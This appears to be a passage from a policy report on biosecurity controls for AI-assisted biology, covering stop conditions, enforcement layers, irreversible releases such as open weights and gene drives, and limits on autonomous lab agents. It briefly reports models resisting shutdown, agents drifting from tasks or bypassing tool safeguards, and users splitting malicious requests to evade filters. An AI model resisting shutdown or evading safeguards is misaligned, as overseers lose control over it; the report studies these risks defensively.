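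Lists are the easiest stop conditions to apply, but AI design may weaken them. Wicaksono and Parikesit (2026), in *From prompts to genomes*, point out that comparing a generated sequence with known ones gives weaker evidence of its function when it differs greatly from all of them.

Outcome triggers come closest to what people worry about. They still need precise wording, and *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) found no comprehensive account of which biological outcomes should count as concerning. Forecasting an outcome requires judgement. Measuring it is more objective, but by the time a virus exceeds a growth benchmark, it already exists. Outcome triggers therefore belong mainly in the review before an experiment, with measurements as a backup.

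Two of the three triggers that Panjabi proposes for AI in biology concern capability. One is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgement. The other is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. Developers use similar thresholds for their models. A developer or regulator can use such triggers to decide when to tighten safeguards everywhere, but the triggers are little help to a technician deciding whether to start tomorrow's run.

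Panjabi's remaining trigger is an action, which occurs when an AI-generated sequence of concern reaches a DNA synthesis provider or an automated laboratory. Recognising such a sequence requires knowing that AI generated it, so he calls for watermarks and tracing tools. He pairs each trigger with measures like these, most of which would help people notice it. He does not say who should halt what once a trigger occurs, so his proposals are not yet complete stop conditions.

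Action triggers are easy to automate, but they can be unrelated to danger. In Toronto, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a busy instrument or a sample already in the queue. None of these reasons concerned a hazard, and Liu and colleagues say their checks do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

It often helps to combine an action with a list. The action, such as placing an order, determines when the software checks, and the list determines what it checks for. The list can name what is permitted instead of what is prohibited, so that anything else halts the work. Nobody then has to foresee every danger, but the rule will stop more work that is new but harmless.

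*PACE-SIMS* separates hard criteria, which automatically invalidate a measurement, from advisory criteria, which someone must judge in context. A laboratory could similarly reserve hard stops for deviations that can be judged without context and send the rest to a gate.

### Where to enforce the rule

The first possible place for a stop is the AI model, which can refuse a request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that further training can undo refusal training. In mid-2025, the brief described refusal training for specialised biological tools as only theoretical, partly because it is unclear what counts as a dangerous output.

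Writing the stop into the model's standing instructions is not enough either. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez describes, models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in their standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

Software permissions don't depend on the model's cooperation, but they protect only the systems they cover. In Toronto, the laboratory server stopped nine of the 12 requests, and the computer controlling the instrument stopped the other three. When the agent tried to submit a sample before the researcher had enabled it to act, the software blocked the request, and the agent posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to see.

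A laboratory interlock is a control that keeps equipment from running until some condition is met. *La Agente Óptima*, a September 2026 paper on laboratories run by agents, describes one in which an agent can request a setup remotely, but a technician must log in at the robot's own computer and certify that the listed vials match those in the machine. The software refuses the certification if any vial lacks a position. This keeps a remote user from starting with the wrong setup, but it doesn't require the technician to judge whether the experiment is wise. Software interlocks can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.

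An institution's review committee can consider the purpose of the whole project, which no interlock can do. But the committee depends on what researchers tell it, and it does not meet overnight, when a robot may be running.

A funder can make all these controls a condition of funding and threaten to withdraw the money if they lapse. But as the EcoHealth case shows, the funder may learn of a breach very late. Batalis found that most US research oversight relies on federal funding, which leaves gaps for privately funded work. The programme that regulates certain high-risk pathogens and toxins is an exception because it applies to everyone who holds them.

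The fastest controls generally use the least information about the project, so it makes sense to put precise triggers in permissions and interlocks, leave predicted outcomes to reviewers, and use the funding term to require the institution to maintain both. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layers that fail independently. Two checks that use the same approved limit are not independent, because if someone wrongly raises that limit, both checks will apply the wrong one.

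### Safety constraints in a design specification

Wicaksono and Parikesit propose building safety rules into future systems that turn a plain-language request into a genome design. A "Constraint Compiler" would first convert the request into a specification that software can check. The specification would list what to design, the goals, hard constraints, softer objectives, containment assumptions, intended use, DNA screening requirements and refusal triggers. The system would ask the user for any missing information. A language model could help interpret the request, but formal software would encode and verify the result.

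The candidate designs then go through six groups of tests, starting with whether the sequence is well formed and ending with safety and governance. The user receives either a range of designs with a test report or a refusal with a recorded reason.

The difference between a hard constraint and a softer objective matters a great deal here. Let s(x) be how well a design x meets its goal and r(x) its risk score. If safety is one objective among several, the software looks for the design with the highest value of

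s(x) − λr(x)

where λ is the weight on risk. If safety is a hard constraint, the software looks for the highest s(x) among designs with

r(x) ≤ r_max

Suppose design A scores 80 on its goal and 1 on risk, while design B scores 95 and 4. With λ = 3, the software subtracts three times the risk score from the goal score, so A gets 77, B gets 83, and the software chooses B. A hard limit of 2 on risk rules out B, however well it performs. The first method is a form of graded weighing, and the second is a hard stop inside the software.

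The stop condition is only as reliable as r(x), which will probably be least reliable for the most novel designs. A user can also lie about the intended use. Wicaksono and Parikesit want developers to measure how often such systems wrongly accept or refuse requests, and warn that relying on a single score can hide failures elsewhere.

### Work split into harmless-looking parts

Any rule that checks one step at a time can let a dangerous project through, because each step may look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum says that automated filters can miss malicious requests that users split into seemingly benign parts or spread across accounts.

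The same thing can happen without bad intent, when an agent takes one sensible step after another until it has left its task. Perez cites a study of such drift in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Laboratories may not do as well.

The usual advice is that a stop condition should cover the whole project. Suppose a rule allows at most three changes to a protein in each design round. After five rounds, the protein could differ from the original in 15 places without breaking the rule. If the limit instead applies to the total number of differences from the original, work stops at the fourth change. Limits on orders and experiments can also be set as running totals.

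The stop condition should define a project by its people, materials and purpose, because a group could give two halves of the work separate names, or different companies could each handle a part and see nothing suspicious. One person should keep a record of every order and run. Companies can also watch an account's behaviour over time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this may reveal a pattern that no single request would, but it is difficult to do without invading privacy or flagging honest researchers.

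### Exceptions that grow

Exceptions are often made for a good reason but defined broadly. An earlier US framework for reviewing research on enhanced pandemic pathogens excluded activities associated with disease surveillance and with vaccine development or production. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, warned in a draft (NSABB, 2022) that these "could be broadly interpreted as blanket exclusions" and called for urgent reviews. The board later recommended removing the blanket exclusions and quickly evaluating research that was critical for public health or national security (NSABB, 2023).

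Under this remedy, an emergency exception speeds up the decision on a project, but somebody still has to make that decision. The current US policy also offers expedited review, with a target of 30 days instead of 90. "Critical to national security" can still be read fairly broadly, so faster review alone won't keep people from overusing the exception.

A group can also require each exception to expire on a fixed date and to name the person outside the project who approved it. The group should count its exceptions. If it grants them every month, the stop probably covers too much, and rewriting it would be more honest than continuing to grant exceptions.

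### Drafting a stop for the vaccine project

The university group from the earlier example wants a more stable influenza surface protein for a vaccine. The first draft of its stop condition might be "Stop if the work becomes dangerous." Most researchers would agree with this condition, but it would almost never stop them, because it leaves the group to decide what is dangerous during the experiment. The word "becomes" also suggests waiting until the danger exists.

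A better draft has wording for all nine parts.

| Part | Wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | This rule covers all design, ordering and laboratory work for the vaccine project, by people or the AI agent, in every account and laboratory. | Moving a step elsewhere does not avoid the rule. |
| Trigger | Halt if a request has a design goal other than the protein's stability or yield, includes any other viral gene, or involves live virus. | Software or staff can check each item before the step happens. |
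| Evidence | One matching request is enough. Treat a request with missing records as a match. | Nobody has to prove that harm is likely. |
| Who may halt | The software refuses the request. Any project member or laboratory employee may halt the work, and the biosafety officer must do so on learning of a match. | Many people can act, and one has a duty to. |
| Halting | Block new requests, cancel pending orders and runs, secure samples under the written shutdown plan, and keep all records. | Earlier instructions do not continue, and the laboratory reaches a safe state. |
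| Time | Block new requests immediately, cancel pending ones within an hour, and secure samples within four hours. | Nobody can put off the halt until the end of the experiment. |
| Who is told | Tell the biosafety officer immediately, and the cloud laboratory and funder within 24 hours. The officer opens a review the next working day. | The report reaches someone who must act on it. |
| Exceptions | None. In a declared outbreak, reviewers decide within two working days, and work stays halted until then. | Urgency speeds up the review without replacing it. |
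| Restart | The biosafety officer and a reviewer from outside the group confirm the cause and the correction in writing, and a test shows that the software refuses the same request. | The group has to fix the problem before it resumes. |

The trigger describes the limits of what this project needs, without using the word "dangerous". The group knows those limits much better than it knows the probability of a disaster. The time limits are examples, and the laboratory would have to check that staff could secure the samples safely in four hours.

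The better draft will sometimes stop harmless work. If the group later wants a protein that is easier to purify, the software will reject the new goal until reviewers add it to the permitted list, which may delay the work by a few days. The group should set up a way to request such changes before the project starts, because otherwise someone will be tempted to edit the record directly, as happened in Toronto.

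## Release that cannot be recalled

The vaccine group's stop condition relies on staff being able to undo earlier steps, for example by cancelling an order or securing samples. Once the group publishes its model, data or paper, nobody can take it back. An organism that spreads by itself outdoors is just as hard to retrieve.

| Release | What the people responsible lose | What may still help later |
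|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Control over who uses the model, for what purpose and with which safeguards | Defences outside the model, such as screening of DNA orders |
| Sensitive data or results | Control over who knows them | Warning labels, or repair of a weakness that the publication exposed |
| Organisms that spread | Control over where they go and how they evolve | Perhaps a second release that counteracts the first |

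### Open weights

Developers can publish a biological AI model's code, training data and weights separately. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper, Carter and Butchello (2026) explain what each part lets others do. The code shows how the model works, but producing a trained model also requires data. A skilled user with both and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. The weights and code together are the finished model. Anyone who has them can share it without oversight, and some version will probably remain available permanently.

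Several common safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Users then reach it through an API, which lets them send requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

A developer who hosts a model can monitor how many requests each user sends and what they ask for. Several experts told Carter and Butchello that even simple monitoring can flag unusual use. A downloaded copy normally sends nothing back, so the developer has no record of how it is used.

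Once a model's weights are released, access to them cannot be revoked. A host can close the account of someone who lied about their project, but a person who has downloaded the weights keeps them. A licence can forbid misuse or further sharing, and it may influence universities and companies, but it is unlikely to deter anyone planning a biological attack.

The host of a model can replace a weak filter for every user at once, but after the model is released, a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. Developers also build new models by further training released ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that developers had built 253 of the 1,196 models in its database this way, 58 of them from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. If somebody discovered a dangerous ability in a popular base model, withdrawing that model would leave all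 the models built from it in use.

Output screening checks what a model has generated before the user sees it. Hanke and colleagues cite AlphaFold Server, Google DeepMind's online service for predicting protein structures, whose developers explored screening and the blocking of a small number of viral protein sequences. They say such filters are meaningful only in a controlled environment such as an API. Users who run a model on their own computers can choose not to use the filter.

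After release, the remaining protection has to come from the weights themselves or from other organisations, such as the companies that screen DNA orders.

### How many tools are already open

The most often cited survey on this question comes from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It covers eight categories of AI-enabled biological tools, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. Chan and colleagues count 1,107 tools from 76 countries in the survey, while Zakaria (2026) gives 1,131 in the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The survey team assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools in detail, scoring each on the abilities that could help with misuse and on its maturity and availability.

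RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools red, which indicates high concern, and another 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the finding that 61.5% of the high-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

Eight tools is a small basis for a percentage reported to a decimal place. Availability also counted towards the score, so an open tool was more likely to get a red rating. Chan and colleagues report that the survey also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was, which may be more informative. If developers had been holding back their more dangerous tools, the more capable ones should have been harder to get.

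Hanke and colleagues report the often repeated figure that fewer than 1.5% of biological models have any safeguards. It comes from Epoch AI, whose database covers models released since about September 2024. Of these models, 3.2% had a documented safeguard, but more than half of those were leading general language models. Without them, the share was 1.4%, or roughly 17 models, only about one of which filtered requests or outputs during use. Another study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards in 3% of 375 biological tools.

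These figures show how many developers documented a safeguard, but Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked. Most biological models pose little risk and need no safeguard, so a model without a documented one is not necessarily dangerous. The concern is a high-risk tool that is fully open and has no protection that would still work after the tool is copied.

### A safeguard meant to survive release

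Developers can try to build protection into the weights by leaving certain data out of training. Evo 2, a genomic model from the Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, but its developers excluded viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that this exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

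Unlike a filter, the exclusion cannot be switched off. Every copy of the model has the same gap, including copies the developers don't know about. However, later work partly restored the missing ability.

Data exclusion is a useful safeguard but a poor reason to treat a release as permanently safe. Trump and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider what a model could plausibly do with additional biological data, as well as what it can do when tested. A developer who relies on a gap in the data should therefore assume that this protection will weaken each year.

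Excluding data also gives a worse tool to a group studying human viruses to design a vaccine, just as it would to an attacker. Developers have to decide before training what to exclude, which is one reason Hanke and colleagues want reviews to take place before development starts.

### Publishing data and results

A published result can't be made secret again. The best-known dispute over this began in 2011, when research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers on modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, initially recommended leaving out details of the methods. A World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of its value for public health.

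The National Academies workshop record *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) includes Michael Imperiale's account that the journals, the authors and NIH did not follow the initial recommendation. In the view of Imperiale, a founding member of the board, "the publication stage is way too late" for a stop. The experiments are over by then, and authors can send a rejected paper to one journal after another until one accepts it.

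The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers in response to the dispute. It has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. This may be because few dangerous papers arrive or because editors find it hard to refuse finished work.

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so they can check them earlier. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions and examine riskier ones more closely. At Dryad, a repository for research data, human curators check every submission and refer authors to repositories with tighter access when open publication is unsuitable.

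Remedies after release are weak. When a journal retracts a study, other people still have the data. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad suggested adding labels that tell informed readers about problems with public data. Such labels would help careful scientists avoid bad data, but they might also draw a malicious reader's attention to dangerous data.

A better remedy exists when a publication reveals a weakness that somebody can fix. For example, developers could patch the flaw in DNA screening software. Carter and Butchello describe how Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged tiered access to the riskier data and tools from the study that found the flaw. If the details become public before the patch is ready, attackers can use them in the meantime.

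A published fact about what makes a virus more dangerous cannot be patched, and it may become riskier over time because new tools can make old data more useful. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop that information considered low-risk at release can become high-risk later. Reviewers should therefore ask what a much better model could learn from a dataset, even if today's models can do little with it.

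### Organisms that spread

A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it gives the animals no advantage. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A self-spreading vaccine is a virus modified to pass from animal to animal and immunise each one. Its main proposed use is in wildlife that carries diseases people can catch.

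A simple model shows why a gene drive is difficult to call back. Let q be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive. Suppose mating is random, the drive does no harm to its carriers, and every animal with at least one copy passes the drive to all its offspring. The share without the drive is then squared in each generation:

1 − q′ = (1 − q)²

If q starts at 1%, it reaches about 28% after five generations and 92% after eight. Mosquitoes can complete eight generations within a year. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1%. Real drives would spread less neatly because they may weaken their carriers and populations can evolve resistance. Even so, a team that notices a problem after a few generations may be too late to catch the carriers.

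How far a self-spreading vaccine spreads depends on R, the average number of animals that each vaccinated animal infects. If R is below 1, the vaccine dies out, and a release in N animals reaches about N/(1 − R) in total. Vaccinating 1,000 animals would therefore reach about 2,000 when R is 0.5 and 10,000 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or above, the vaccine can keep spreading until it runs short of animals to infect. A designer might aim for a safely low R, but R can rise after release because viruses evolve and versions that spread better leave more copies.

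Researchers can reduce these risks by working in phases, moving from the laboratory to large cages, then to a small open trial at an isolated site, and finally to wider use, with a review before each phase. This works well for organisms that die out without repeated releases, such as sterile male mosquitoes. With a self-sustaining gene drive, even a small open trial may amount to a full release, because a few escaped carriers could be enough to start the spread. A hard stop therefore belongs before the first open trial. Until then, researchers can learn a good deal from cage experiments and from versions of the drive that fade out after some generations.

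Scientists have proposed releasing a second gene drive to overwrite the first. This might limit the damage, but the second release would also be irreversible, and the population would still carry altered DNA. A drive that reduces a mosquito population could affect other species in ways that a second drive would not repair.

Delay could also mean more deaths from malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. An effective gene drive could save more lives than almost any other project in this field. Mosquitoes cross borders, so the people who would bear the risks may live in different countries from those who would benefit. One government's approval is hardly enough, because neighbouring countries cannot refuse the release.

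NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from August, covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings". NIH plans to provide separate biosafety material for gene-drive organisms, but a decision to release them outdoors needs a regulator with authority outside the laboratory.

### The case for openness

Openness lets other scientists check a result, find errors and build on the work. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* credits open-weight models in general with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools, but also says that nobody can contain them after release. Managed access can preserve part of this benefit by giving reviewers and verified researchers the full model under an agreement. Carter and Butchello note that the code alone may be enough to judge a developer's contribution. But the agreement will exclude some critics the developer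 doesn't know, and they are sometimes the ones who find the error.

Access for poorer laboratories is a harder problem, because checks of whether a user is legitimate tend to favour large, established institutions over newer and less wealthy ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello reply that open weights are not always usable, since running a model takes computing power and technical skill, and that a low-cost, well-designed API may reach more people. They want funders to offer free or low-cost hosting to developers who manage access properly. But a laboratory that depends on a host can lose its tool if the host runs out of money or changes its terms, a risk it would not face with a downloaded copy.

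Restrictions can also slow defensive research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommends protecting biological tools and datasets that also contribute to current medical advances. Defenders would need reliable access to them under such a system. Trump and colleagues warn that a narrow definition of a trusted defender would favour groups with prestige and government connections. They would count diagnostic laboratories, biosafety officers, agricultural health authorities and scientists in regions where outbreaks are likely as trusted defenders.

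Finally, a release may add little risk. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another one mainly inconveniences honest users. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also found that studies of how AI increases biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative. More evidence is now available, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI systems can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this.

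The argument about equivalents is sound when the equivalent exists. A reviewer should ask which model it is and compare the two models on the ability that causes concern. Similar overall scores are not enough, because a model can be ordinary in general and unusually good at one dangerous task.

### Choices short of refusal

Refusing to release anything is seldom the only alternative. A developer can delay, release in stages, manage access or withhold one component.

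Delaying a model's release is worthwhile when somebody uses the time to prepare defenses. Trump and colleagues call the period between discovering a worrying ability and releasing the model an "embargo window". In their main example, from cybersecurity, Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. This gave defenders a head start on repairs. In biology, the equivalent work might be updating DNA screening or validating a diagnostic test.

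Trump and colleagues want each embargo to begin with a written trigger that describes the tested ability, the evidence needed for release and who decides, and to end when the defensive work is complete. A US executive order of June 2026, written with cybersecurity in mind, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues consider 30 days a poor measure of readiness in biology, where an assessment may take weeks or months. They also warn that a company could use an embargo to protect its market, so they call for independent audits and public reports on what changed.

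Staged release starts narrowly and widens as evidence accumulates, because a developer can give more people access later but can't take copies back. EvolutionaryScale, for instance, offers its ESM3 protein model through an API and openly provides only a smaller version, for academic research. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory pointed out at the National Academies workshop that some products are harder to release in stages. With a biological design system, a person either has access or does not, and anyone who receives a copy can pass it on. A stage that includes downloads is therefore partly irreversible, even if only a few people take part.

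Managed access can last indefinitely. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels, with looser requirements for people who use a model through an API than for those who receive the full model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad genomic or protein model without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
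| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason to access it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes, with new experimental data on variants | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to access it |

A level 2 check might involve an institutional email address. Level 3 adds stronger proof of identity and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community, and level 4 adds documents about the project. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a related system in which research institutions vouch for their staff, software screens outputs, and the host looks for behaviour that does not fit the declared purpose. This system would need no new legislation.

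Managed-access systems are still new. After the framework appeared, Yassif wrote for NTI that the next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access. Small academic groups may struggle to keep checking users for years after the student who built the model has left. A user who passes every check can still leak the full model. For high-risk cases, Hanke and colleagues suggest trusted research environments, where researchers work inside a closed system and custodians review the results before anything leaves it.

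The NTI framework uses graded mitigation throughout and has no level at which everyone is refused. Even a high-risk model may be released in full to a verified user with a suitable project. The approach depends on reviewers being right about both the user and the place where the copy will be kept.

Withholding one component sacrifices less than withholding everything, but how much it helps depends on what else is public. Keeping the weights private does little if the code and data are available and training costs almost nothing. Some biological models take only about a day to train on a single graphics processor, according to Epoch AI, while the largest cost millions of dollars. For a small model, the training data may be the part worth protecting, especially if nobody else has them. Authors can also leave sensitive details out of a paper. Epoch AI similarly published its own database without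 the information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

### When release should be a hard stop

A release should be a hard stop when all of these conditions hold:

- Nobody could withdraw it or repair the harm afterwards.
- It could plausibly contribute to severe harm by giving people an ability that nothing already public gives them. Reviewers should include what users could add to it later and what a series of similar releases would do together.
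- Nobody can show that the safeguards that survive release will prevent enough of the harm for as long as copies exist.

If one of the conditions fails, the release can go to a gate, where reviewers should compare it with the best narrower option. Comparing it only with doing nothing is a common mistake. Suppose open weights would bring $10 million in benefits and $6 million in expected harm, while managed access would bring $7 million and $1 million. Open release passes the break-even test with $4 million to spare, but managed access is worth $6 million. The wider release is justified only if

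B_open − B_managed > H_open − H_managed

where B is the benefit and H is the expected harm with safeguards in place. Here the extra benefit is $3 million and the extra harm is $5 million, so the group should keep the weights.

The restart condition should address the fact that caused the stop. For a model, this might be an independent evaluation showing that it lacks the feared ability. For a paper that exposes a weakness, it could be proof that the fix is in use. For a gene drive, reviewers could require evidence from caged populations that a self-limiting version behaves as predicted, and agreement from the countries it might reach. Some releases will never meet their restart condition, and the people who want them should be told this early.

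The vaccine group's model predicts the stability of one influenza protein, so it probably doesn't meet the second condition. But the group retrained it on new experimental data, which Carter and Butchello treat as a reason to consider a higher risk level. A gate is enough for this case. The group can publish its paper and offer the model through an API while a reviewer from outside the project checks what else the model can predict. If the reviewer finds no capabilities beyond those of public models, the group can release the weights.

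## Autonomous execution of laboratory procedures

Unlike a developer who has published a model's weights, a laboratory can cut off an agent's access to its instruments in seconds. It is harder to decide how much the agent may do before a person reviews its work.

### A ladder of autonomy

People call very different laboratory setups autonomous. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) separates scripted automation, where machines repeat fixed steps, from flexible autonomy, where AI helps decide the steps. The ladder below makes finer distinctions, based on what the AI system does before a person has to act.

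| Rung | What the AI system does | What a person can still catch | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions about an experiment | Almost anything, because a person plans and does the work | Refusal of dangerous topics |
| Written plan | Writes the whole protocol | A bad aim, a missing step or a wrong quantity, if the reader knows the field | Expert review |
| Machine instructions | Turns the protocol into code for a robot | Errors that show up in the code or in a simulation | Simulation, review before loading |
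| Dispatch after approval | Prepares a job and sends it once a person agrees | The purpose and materials of each job | Gate |
| Dispatch without approval | Sends jobs within limits that people set earlier | Problems that appear during or after the run | Hard stop at the limits |
| Closed loop | Reads the results and chooses its own next experiment | A gradual change of aim, if somebody compares the rounds | Stop conditions that pause the loop for review |

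Proposals usually place a hard stop at the point where a system could act without human approval. Luhachack and colleagues would ask whether a system only suggests ideas or can also order materials, control instruments and send jobs to a cloud laboratory. If it can do these things, they want a person to approve each external action first. GovAI's proposed stop conditions apply to self-driving laboratories, which have the highest level of autonomy.

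A single machine can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system that writes protocols for people to approve, chooses cell culture conditions by itself, and suggests drugs that researchers then test by hand. A rule about "autonomous laboratories" would not distinguish between these tasks, so a stop condition should refer to the task.

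A system's level of autonomy is a poor guide to its danger unless somebody specifies the limits on what it can do. A closed-loop system that may adjust only six settings of a harmless culture is probably safer than one that can send any job once a tired person clicks "approve".

### What AI systems have done in the laboratory

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write code that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software marked the results in simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours and no help from AI, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Across the benchmark, experts made programming errors as well as biological ones, so biology alone does not explain the gap.

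The team then tried it on a real robot with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which newer models have long surpassed. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the script. When the script didn't compile, the human assistant passed the error message back, and the model usually fixed the fault in one attempt. Sequencing confirmed that all three assemblies succeeded.

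The test was small, with only three runs using a commercial kit, but it shows how little review the assistant's code received. Once a script compiled, the assistant ran it without further changes. A person was present throughout, but the only check on the code was whether it would run. Refusals also added little protection, since code for joining DNA looks much the same whatever the DNA does. Of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.4 refused any of the robot tasks, although several refused tasks elsewhere in the benchmark that were more obviously open to misuse.

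Cell culture is harder to automate because the material is alive. In *BioMARS*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the forerunner of the system described above. It had two robot arms and three kinds of agent: one to write a protocol from published sources, one to turn it into robot commands, and one to inspect the work through cameras. The robot moved three common cell lines to fresh dishes, a routine step called passaging. The cells' viability did not differ significantly from that of cells handled by people, and hands-on time fell from about 60 minutes per cell line to between five and eight.

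In a separate test on 300 protocol steps, the robot commands were 96.4% accurate. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 20-step protocol would be entirely correct only about 48% of the time. Most such errors would only spoil an experiment, but someone would still need to notice them.

BioMARS 2.0, published in November 2026, used its own results to choose its next experiments for one task, growing small pieces of retina-like tissue from stem cells. It tested ten sets of conditions in each of three rounds, and the average score rose from 0.435 to 0.752 and then to 0.923 out of 1. The score measures how closely the tissue resembles successful examples in microscope images, so it is weak evidence of whether the tissue works, and the result comes from a single run. Researchers had fixed in advance which six factors the system could vary and how many experiments it could do, and the system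 could not widen these limits.

The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks also set limits in software, which accepted only designs that used listed ingredients, allowed volumes and the required controls. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients in its notebook entries, and Smith and colleagues bought those they could find commercially and added them to the list. They also changed some stock solutions after early results varied too much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving the protocol required human oversight. It reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates, compared with 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the technical paper.

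Two other demonstrations from autumn 2026 go further in choosing or carrying out experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to a robot scientist called Eve. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that Eve identified open questions about baker's yeast, proposed experiments and used the results to refine its knowledge. 江 reports that AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory that wrote data into DNA and read it back, has also handled DNA synthesis and cancer detection.

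None of these projects involved a dangerous pathogen. The GPT-5 experiments used cell extract and no living organisms, ABC-Bench used standard laboratory bacteria, and AutoDNA used only nucleic acids. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and the result was validated experimentally.

These robots' ability to move liquids accurately would carry over to other organisms, but growing a pathogen and keeping it contained are separate abilities that these projects didn't test. The lack of published evidence that robots can handle pathogens is only weak reassurance, because no responsible laboratory would run the experiment.

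### Controls, in the order a request meets them

An agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. AutoDNA presents each instrument to the model as a service, with a plain description and a fixed way to call it. A laboratory with this design can leave out the services a project does not require. It should also grant separate permissions for reading results, starting runs and ordering materials.

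The agent's permissions have to be kept where it cannot change them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual biological tools. It suggests coordinating safeguards across the model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the surrounding infrastructure.

The approved list should contain whole protocols, with a permitted range for each quantity, rather than individual operations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an agent may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence. For example, heating a tube and handing it to a person are both ordinary, but the order and the interval between them matter. BioMARS 2.0 has only 13 basic actions, and approving each one separately would barely restrict what the robot may do with them.

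An inventory check compares the request with what the laboratory has and what the project may use. An agent can't use an ingredient that the laboratory doesn't have. At Ginkgo, people decided whether to buy new ingredients the model suggested, mainly on scientific grounds, and a safety reviewer could have been added at that step. Software usually checks only a label or a position, so it can miss a tube that contains something else. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* includes sample mix-ups and contamination among the problems that can ruin a sound experiment.

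A person should then authorise the work before any physical step begins. After AutoDNA's publication, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether it had enough human oversight, because people set up an operation and then take no further part in it. Haibo Chen, one of its builders, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments, as Turner recounts. The person approving a job needs a plain-language description of its purpose, organism and materials, because most reviewers would learn little from the robot code.

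Once work begins, a tamper-evident log records it in such a way that nobody can alter an old entry without leaving signs. A common method is to add to each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. If somebody changes Monday's entry, every later code stops matching. This works only if a person or organisation outside the laboratory keeps a recent code for comparison, because otherwise an intruder could recompute all the codes.

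The log should record what the machines did as well as what the agent requested. In the GPT-5 project, incubations planned for 20 hours sometimes ran for a different length of time when the laboratory was busy. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes records that match each line of code to video of the robot and the history of each sample, so that a scientist can inspect an odd step afterwards.

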